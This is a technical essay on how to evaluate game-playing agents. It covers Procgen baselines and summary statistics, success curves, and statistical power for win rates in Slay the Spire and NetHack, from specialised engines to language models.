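Keshari's audit of twelve codebases suggests that researchers rarely choose the action rule deliberately. Of the eleven that sample actions on held-out levels, nine do not specify the rule in the line of code that runs the test. Three of these inherit sampling from a default setting, and six use the sampling built into the training loop.

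Those six codebases also report a running average of test episodes played during training, so the score reflects several successive versions of the agent, not the final one. Keshari examined released code, not published results, and does not claim that any published number is wrong. Sampling actions on both training and held-out levels is consistent, but a researcher who retests the same networks with the greedy rule could get very different scores, so papers should report which rule they used.

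The size of the effect may depend on how weak Keshari's agents were. After 8 million steps, they averaged 0.19 on Procgen's normalised scale. The two rules should nearly agree, as they did in StarPilot, once a network strongly prefers one action in most situations. Still, after 25 million steps in Heist, the greedy agents had a raw score of 0.92 on held-out levels, well below the floor.

The study covers one learning algorithm and half of Procgen's games. Six runs per game were too few to show whether the agents beat chance in BigFish and Bossfight. Other agents may score at chance level in Heist too. Keshari estimates from a graph by Cobbe and colleagues that their agents' held-out score in easy Heist also ended near 2, though under a different test protocol.

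### Measured floors and fixed constants

Procgen's own normalised scores use the formula above, but with fixed constants for each game. To set the lower constant, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with its view of the game blanked out. In CoinRun, this blind agent scored 5 out of 10, because an agent can learn useful habits, such as running right and jumping, without seeing the game. Random play scored only 3.28 on Keshari's held-out levels.

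The choice of reference can change how capable an agent appears. Keshari's CoinRun agents scored 0.36 relative to the random floor and 0.14 relative to the blind agent. In Dodgeball, the sampled agents scored 1.09, above random play (0.47) but below the blind agent (1.5). An agent that beats random play has therefore learned something, but it may not be using what it sees.

Fixed constants make scores comparable between papers that use the same difficulty setting. In FruitBot, for example, the lower constant is −1.5 on easy and 5 on hard. But fixed constants can't correct for a lucky draw of levels. In Heist, random play scored 0.39 points more on the training levels than on the held-out ones. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows that even an agent that has learned nothing can have a gap between its training and held-out scores. Subtracting the same constant from both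 scores leaves the gap unchanged, while subtracting the random-play score measured on each set removes any difference in how easy the sets are for random play. An evaluator can report both references, since a blind agent needs training only once per game and random play is quick to measure on each new draw.

### Four summaries of the same results

Even with a well-chosen reference point, evaluators must decide how to combine results from many instances. The mean is the natural choice if the agent will face instances in the proportions the generator produces, but in games without a maximum score, a few very high results can dominate it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of two algorithms that scored more than 50 times the human level in one Atari game.

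"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Extreme results have little effect on it, and it needs fewer training runs than the median to detect an improvement. The paper recommends it for training runs combined across different games. Applied to the instances of one generator, it discards the hardest quarter, which may be where agents differ most. It also distorts success rates when each result is a single pass/fail attempt. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets an interquartile mean of 70%, and one that succeeds 75% of the time or more gets 100%.

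Other summaries concentrate on the bad results. The *worst case* is the lowest score on any instance. The *worst-fraction average* is the mean over, say, the tenth of instances on which the agent does worst. In this invented example, two agents swap rank depending on the summary:

| Kind of instance | Number | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Medium | 30 | 90% | 85% |
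| Hard | 9 | 10% | 60% |
| Trap | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| **Summary** | | | |
| Mean | | 88.1% | 84.9% |
| Interquartile mean | | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| Average over the worst tenth | | 11.0% | 54.0% |
| Worst case | | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Agent A leads on three of the four summaries, but agent B is far more reliable on the hard instances. The worst-case summary does not reflect this because it depends on a single trap.

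*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* scores programs by their worst case, both to prevent one lucky starting position from inflating a score and to speed up the search for good programs. The search can drop a candidate as soon as it scores lower on one seed than the current best program's lowest score, so it needed only 1.07 playthroughs per candidate on average.

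The minimum tends to fall as the number of seeds grows, which is a serious drawback in a published score. If an agent's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, its expected minimum is about 17 with five seeds and 2 with 50. The minimum can also differ greatly from typical performance. In the game MouseCats, an agent trained with PPO averaged 3,031 points but had a minimum of 595, lower than the minimum of 1,088 for a program found by simple search. The paper gives averages only for PPO, so the program's typical score could be higher or lower than PPO's.

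### The worst levels out of 10,000

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use the worst-fraction average to compare ways of choosing training levels. They generate 10,000 random levels, keep only those where the goal is reachable, and have each agent play every remaining level ten times. Each agent then replays the levels on which it did worst, and they average only the results of these replays.

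The second round matters because the selected levels include many on which the agent was just unlucky. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on every level. Among 10,000 levels, it would win none of its ten attempts on about 10 and exactly one on about 98. Its measured success rate on the worst 1% would therefore be about 9%, even though all the levels are equally hard. Playing those levels again would give about 50%. When levels do differ in difficulty, a smaller bias remains in the other direction, because ten attempts can't identify the hardest levels exactly and the selected ones are on average somewhat easier than the true worst 1%.

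Rutherford and colleagues tested a training method that concentrates on levels the agent solves sometimes but not always. Their main test was a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using a laser range finder. All the training methods had similar average success over the full set of levels, but the new one did clearly better on the worst levels, for a wide range of cutoffs for "worst". In Minigrid, a set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test levels, and the new one again led on the worst generated levels, so an average alone would have hidden most of its advantage.

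This advantage also depended on the generator. When the team halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, the methods performed very similarly even on their worst levels. In the robot task, a similar reduction in obstacles left a clear difference between them, probably because steering the robot is hard even with few obstacles.

The worst-fraction average is taken over each agent's own worst levels, so two agents with the same average may fail on entirely different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared methods level by level, counting how many levels one method solved more often than the other. Their protocol requires at least 100,000 episodes per agent, which is practical in a fast simulator but not for most language-model agents.

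### A curve instead of an average

Grouping instances by difficulty shows where an agent fails as well as how often. A *success curve* gives the agent's success rate ψ(h) at each difficulty h. If the generator produces difficulty h with probability p(h), the mean score is

J = Σ p(h) ψ(h)

The mean therefore combines a property of the agent with a property of the generator, and the curve separates them. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) used such curves to show how one agent can be better at low difficulty and another at high difficulty. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that agents with equal means but different curves are not equivalent, because the mean cannot predict how each will perform on a different mix of difficulties.

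Here are two invented agents on mazes of four route lengths:

| Shortest route | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 82% | 68% |
| 16 steps | 62% | 56% |
| 32 steps | 38% | 44% |
| 64 steps | 18% | 32% |
| Mean, equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% |

If 70% of the mazes have 8-step routes and the other lengths make up 10% each, C leads by 69% to 61%. If 70% have 64-step routes instead, D leads by 39% to 31%. An evaluator with both curves can calculate these scores without running another test, as long as the kind of maze at each length doesn't change.

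To find the difficulty at which an agent succeeds half the time, the evaluator can fit a logistic curve, much as in item response theory:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ L

Here P is the success rate, L is the route length, and β controls how much each doubling of the route reduces success. When P is 50%, the left side is zero, so

L = 2^(α/β)

The fit for agent C has α = 4.5 and β = 1, which puts its 50% point at 2^4.5, or about 23 steps. The fit for agent D has α = 2.25 and β = 0.5, which gives the same 50% point. The 50% point alone can't distinguish these agents either, so the evaluator also needs to report the slope β.

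*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applies this method to language models. It rates questions from 0 to 5 on scales such as how much natural-science knowledge they demand, and defines a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4.3 will still get some level 3 questions wrong and some level 5 questions right.

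Equal steps along the difficulty axis don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. The research organisation METR measures difficulty by how long a software task takes a skilled person, and reports the task length at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's original method assumes that each doubling of task length lowers a model's log odds of success, the left side of the formula above, by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and their version predicted held-out results better.

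They found that METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are hand-designed, but route length in a generated maze could have the same problem. A setting such as obstacle density can be worse, because if success falls and then rises again as density increases, the curve can cross 50% twice, leaving no single 50% point.

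The same graph should show the success rate of random play. Random moves solve short mazes much more often than long ones, so a high success rate on short mazes may reflect little skill.

### What a success curve costs

If the logistic shape is right, estimating the 50% point takes no more attempts than estimating the average success rate reasonably precisely. Suppose agents C and D each make 100 attempts, 25 at each route length and each on a new maze. The standard error of the average is just under 5 percentage points for both agents. The standard error of the 50% point is about 17% of the route length for C and 33% for D, because D's flatter curve makes it harder to locate.

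With 100 attempts per agent, the difference between the two slopes is only about 1.7 standard errors. It would take about 270 attempts per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

Checking the shape of the curve without assuming it is logistic takes the most attempts. Measuring the success rate at five difficulty levels, each with a standard error of about 5 points, takes about 500. Researchers who study perception face the same problem when they measure how often people detect stimuli of different strengths. *Psychophysical measurements in children* estimates that an accurate full curve may need more than 100 trials at each of at least five levels. For a quick test of vision, *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* simulated only 60 to 120 trials over nine levels, but notes that a typical experiment would use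 more trials per level.

A *staircase* procedure can find the 50% point with fewer attempts. The generator makes the next maze longer after a success and shorter after a failure, so the route length settles where success and failure are equally likely. If the generator lengthens the maze only after two successes in a row, the route length settles where the chance of two successes is 50%, which means a success rate of about 71%.

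A staircase places most of its attempts near one point, so it gives little information about the slope. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* therefore recommends fixed levels when both the slope and the 50% point are unknown. It found that three levels were enough when using a statistical model that pools data from many people. A benchmark that tests many agents at the same levels could pool its data similarly.

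## Verdicts on current agents in generated games

Published win rates for Slay the Spire, a card game with a generated map and random rewards, range from zero to 98%. The results conflict much less than that range suggests, because they come from both the original game and its 2026 sequel, from the easiest and hardest settings, and from samples of ten to a few thousand runs.

### The same model at two settings

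*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, an Epoch AI benchmark in which language models play the game by clicking on the screen. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises the results. At the original game's easiest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs. At the hardest, Astra won 17%, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, and the other models won almost none. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win even at the easiest setting.

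Astra's win rate is 81 points lower on the hardest setting than on the easiest. A test on only the easiest setting would suggest that language models have nearly solved the game, while a test on only the hardest would suggest that most of them can't play it. The improvement over six months, by contrast, came from better models, since the setting stayed the same.

Sol's lead over Astra at the hardest setting is only three points, and the newsletter gives no run counts, seeds or intervals. With win rates of 20% and 17%, V is 0.16 + 0.141 = 0.301, and the earlier formula for separate draws gives about 2,600 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 100 runs each, the 95% intervals would be 13% to 29% for Sol and 11% to 26% for Astra. It is safer to treat the two as tied unless a test is far larger than that. Astra's lead over the weaker models is much easier to establish, since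 about 50 runs each would usually be enough to separate a model that wins 17% from one that wins 1%.

Neither setting is well suited to ranking models. The best models are all within ten points of a perfect score at the easiest setting, and all but two are close to zero at the hardest. The original game has 20 difficulty levels, called Ascension levels, above the basic one, and a level in the middle would probably spread their scores out more.

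Epoch also tested models on the sequel, because models may have read a great deal about the original, which came out nearly a decade ago. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, twice its rate in the original. Mantell and Stewart point out that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, which fits the estimated win rates of top human players, 85% in the original and about 95% in the sequel. On the log-odds scale that the Rasch model uses, Astra gained 1.0 unit in the sequel and the top players gained 1.2. The sequel was easier for both by roughly the same amount, so there is no sign that Astra had an unusual advantage in the older game. This is weak evidence, because the human figures are estimates and the uncertainty in Astra's gain could easily be larger than the difference between the two gains.

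### What zero wins can rule out

Earlier in 2026, language models appeared unable to win the sequel. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang et al., 2026) cites a public AGI-Eval leaderboard on which five model configurations had no wins at the lowest difficulty. The game's developer reported a human win rate of 16% at the same setting.

The leaderboard's rows rest on different numbers of runs, which matters a great deal for a score of zero. An agent with a true win rate of p loses n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest win rate that n straight losses leave plausible:

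p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs, all lost | Highest plausible win rate | Chance that an agent with a 16% win rate loses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 42% |
| 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% |

An agent that plays better than the average human could therefore still lose ten runs in a row. If each of the five configurations had lost ten runs, the 50 losses together would suggest that the group's average win rate was probably below 6%, though any one of the five could still have a much higher rate.

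A row of zeros also hides differences between agents. If one agent wins 1% of runs and another wins 8%, there is a 39% chance that both lose all of their first ten and appear tied on the leaderboard. An easier setting would remove this *floor effect*. More runs would too, but at these win rates it would take well over a hundred.

Partial credit is another way to compare agents that win few or no runs. Cheng and colleagues give 100 points for a win and otherwise the number of the floor reached plus 52/3 points for each boss defeated, so an agent that dies on floor 40 after two bosses scores about 75. This score separates losing agents with far fewer runs, but it rewards survival. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding more cards to the deck helps a player survive early fights but often hurts the chance of winning the run, because the final bosses require a deck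 whose damage keeps growing during a fight. An agent could therefore earn more partial credit than another agent while winning fewer runs.

Cheng and colleagues also built their own agent, which receives the game state and legal moves as text, in a new prompt for each decision. At the lowest difficulty, it won three of ten runs without stored lessons from earlier runs and six of ten with a library of strategic advice. The 95% intervals are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.37. Three versions with advice each won six of ten, but pooling their results (18 wins in 30 runs) lowers the p-value only to about 0.15. If the true win rates are 30% and 60%, detecting the difference would take about 40 runs per version.

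Ten runs were too few to show that the advice helped, but enough to show that language models could win. Three wins rule out a win rate near zero, though even a fairly good agent could have lost all ten. Both the model and the software around it changed between the leaderboard and this test, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't matched. The game may have changed too, since its developer repaired the linked random streams in June. By October, Astra was winning 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. A drop in difficulty can't explain that result, because the difficulty had gone up.

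### Few wins carry little information

When agents rarely win, even a large relative improvement is hard to detect. *sts-rl-agent* describes a small neural network that makes every decision outside combat in the original game, at the lowest difficulty, while a search program plays the fights. On the same 50 seeds, a set of hand-written rules won three runs (6%) and the network won seven (14%). The strongest possible case for the network is that it won the same three seeds as the rules and four more. Four seeds out of four in its favour give a p-value of 0.125, and any other overlap gives a higher one, so these win totals could not have been significant. The average floor reached rose from 31.2 to 42.5, which is probably better evidence for the network because every run contributes to it.

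Thousands of runs can also be too few to tell two agents apart. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained networks for five of the game's characters and played each on 2,560 seeds at the highest difficulty, Ascension 10. With the Silent, the released network won 61 runs and an earlier version won 47. That is 30% more wins, but of the seeds that only one version won, the released network won 54 and the earlier version won 40, which gives a p-value of 0.18. With the Ironclad, who wins about one run in six, the split was 269 to 187 and the p-value was below 0.001.

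The same Ironclad network won 39.3% of runs at Ascension 9 and 15.6% at Ascension 10, where the player has to beat a second final boss. Ascension 9 would be more informative for comparing networks of this strength. It would be the wrong test for claims about the game's hardest setting, since most runs won at Ascension 9 would not be won at Ascension 10.

### Engines built for the game

Specialised engines do far better than language models. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes an engine that learned the original game from scratch on a desktop computer, playing 13.8 million games in about a month. It won 90 of 100 runs (95% interval about 83% to 94%) as the Ironclad at Ascension 20, the top level, without knowing the seed.

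That interval includes 85%, the estimate for top human players, so the result doesn't establish that Amber Eye is better than they are. If its true win rate is 90%, it would need about 360 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats 85%, even if the human figure were exact and applied to the same character. Its longest winning streak, 19 games, adds no further evidence of skill, because 90 wins and 10 losses in random order contain a longer streak about four times out of five.

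AlphaDefect, built by Chen and colleagues, plays the sequel at Ascension 10 with a separate network for each of six characters. When it also searches ahead in the hardest fights, it wins 67.6% to 80.3% of runs, depending on the character. The Defect has the highest win rate, measured on 1,500 seeds, with an interval of 78.2% to 82.3%.

The Ironclad allows a comparison with one character throughout:

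| Agent | Game | Difficulty | Runs | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber Eye | Original | Ascension 20 | 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| AlphaDefect, with search | Sequel, v0.113.1 | Ascension 10 | 1,000 | 73.1% | 70.3–75.8% |
| AlphaDefect, without search | Sequel, v0.113.1 | Ascension 10 | 1,000 | 67.9% | 64.9–70.7% |
| Chen and Xie's network | Sequel, v0.107.1 | Ascension 10 | 2,560 | 15.6% | 14.2–17.1% |

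Only the two AlphaDefect rows share a version, a difficulty and a set of seeds, so their difference of 5.2 points (interval 2.2 to 8.2) is a fair estimate of what the search adds. Amber Eye's 17-point lead over AlphaDefect can't be interpreted the same way, because the games and the amount of computation differ. Amber Eye examined 262,000 positions for every move, while AlphaDefect's search runs 32 simulations. Amber Eye also had to beat the Heart, an extra final boss, for a run to count as a win. A test without this requirement counts some runs as wins that would fail under Amber Eye's.

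Differences between versions of the sequel can be large enough to matter. Chen and Xie give two results for another agent, Spire Mentor, at Ascension 10. Its developer reported an average of 14% over five characters, but Chen and Xie got 8.8% when they ran it in their own software. They say the developer's copy of the game engine still gave the player rewards after the first of the two final bosses.

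A similar effect probably doesn't explain why AlphaDefect does so much better than GPT-6 Astra, which played v0.107.1. A shift as large as Spire Mentor's, measured in log odds, would raise Astra's 35% only to about 48%. Some of AlphaDefect's lead may come from its interface. Astra works through the screen, whereas AlphaDefect reads exact records of every card and enemy, along with calculated consequences such as how much health the player would lose by ending the turn. When Chen and colleagues removed those calculations and trained the Ironclad's network further, its win rate was 8.3 percentage points lower than a control's.

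The comparison with humans needs similar care. Players of all levels who uploaded their runs won 11% to 20% of them at Ascension 10, about the same as the developer's figure of 16% at the lowest difficulty. The rates are probably similar because the people who play the harder setting and upload their runs are better players. AlphaDefect's win rate is well above that group's, but below the estimated 95% for the best humans.

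### Seeds that helped to choose the agent

AlphaDefect never trained on its test seeds, but Chen and colleagues used some of them to choose between networks or search settings, and they mark which ones. This favours whichever network was lucky on those seeds. At the end of the Defect's training, scores on 1,000 seeds varied between successive versions of the network with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If all of that variation were chance, picking the best of ten versions would inflate the score by about 1.8 points.

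The Regent's results show the effect on a small scale. Its final network imitates a combination of several earlier ones, which Chen and colleagues chose using the test seeds. The final network scored 1.7 points higher than the one it started from on those seeds, but 0.9 points lower on fresh seeds. Neither difference is significant, and a change of this size is small next to a win rate above 70%, but it is enough to reverse a decision about which network to release. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their main evaluations on seeds they drew after making all their choices, and search still helped, by 2.4 to 5.6 points.

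They also checked the results outside their own test software. In 866 runs of the released game on a public livestream, the networks won 645, compared with an expected 642.5. During one stretch, a loading error erased the Regent network's information about cards and relics, and it won only 11 of 28 runs. After the error was fixed, it won 117 of 151. Twenty-eight runs would be far too few to judge the Regent's two networks, but they were enough to reveal a fault that lowered the win rate by 38 percentage points.

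### A path to victory in NetHack

NetHack results are harder to interpret. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a generated dungeon, carry it back to the top and then cross several more realms. If the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon.

Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) write in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that both hand-written bots and AI agents, most recently GPT-6 Astra, have won only narrowly, on lucky seeds and with roles that suit beginners. Such a win shows that Astra can finish the game, but its win rate can't be estimated without knowing the number of attempts. One win in ten attempts gives an interval of 2% to 40%, and one in a hundred gives 0.2% to 5%. These intervals apply only to the roles tested, and only if the evaluator fixed the number of attempts beforehand and counted every loss.

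Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, a company that makes software for testing other software. Its system can now "find a path to victory" within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, and in under two minutes for half of those. The system is a *fuzzer*, a program that tries large numbers of different inputs in search of a particular outcome, normally a crash but here a win. The successful path is one of many continuations that the search explored on that seed, not the result of a single attempt.

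The difference can be enormous. Suppose a player wins one game in a thousand on every seed. If a search lets this player try each seed n times and counts the seed as won when any attempt succeeds, its success rate is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 1,609 attempts per seed, a player that loses 999 of every 1,000 games on average has an 80% chance of winning at least once. The extra attempts raise this chance without making the player any better.

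Returning to saved positions makes the search far more efficient. Suppose a game has ten stages and the player has an even chance of surviving each. One attempt from start to finish succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the search saves the position after every stage and retries from there, it needs two tries per stage on average, or 20 in all, about as much play as two full games. With a limit of six tries per stage, it reaches the end on 85% of seeds.

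In NetHack, a retry can change the player's luck as well as their decisions, because a different action can lead to different random numbers. The search therefore keeps lucky dice rolls along with good moves. In 2019, a bot called SWAGGINZZZ predicted and manipulated the game's random numbers to win very quickly. Slay the Spire players have a milder trick called *save and load*, where they quit during a fight and replay it with the same cards coming up.

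Amber Eye and AlphaDefect search too, but their results are still win rates. AlphaDefect's search draws new random futures before each decision, because the real one is supposed to be hidden from it. The chosen move is then final, so if the real cards turn out badly, the run is lost. Chen and colleagues found and fixed one leak of hidden information in their search, and list some smaller ones that remain. AlphaDefect restarts fights from saved positions during training, but this doesn't affect the test as long as every test run starts from the beginning and counts once.

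Antithesis's 80% is a lower bound on the share of seeds that have a winning sequence of decisions. Whether a given seed has one is the second of the two questions that Forgotten Arbiter separated for Slay the Spire. A longer time limit could raise the figure without any improvement in play. The 80% is impressive as a search result, and useful to a company that looks for rare events in software. But between the few lucky wins and the 80% of seeds, both the methods and the way of counting changed, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed to the rise. To measure a win rate, Antithesis would have to fix its strategy, draw new seeds and roles, and let the strategy play each game once without going back.
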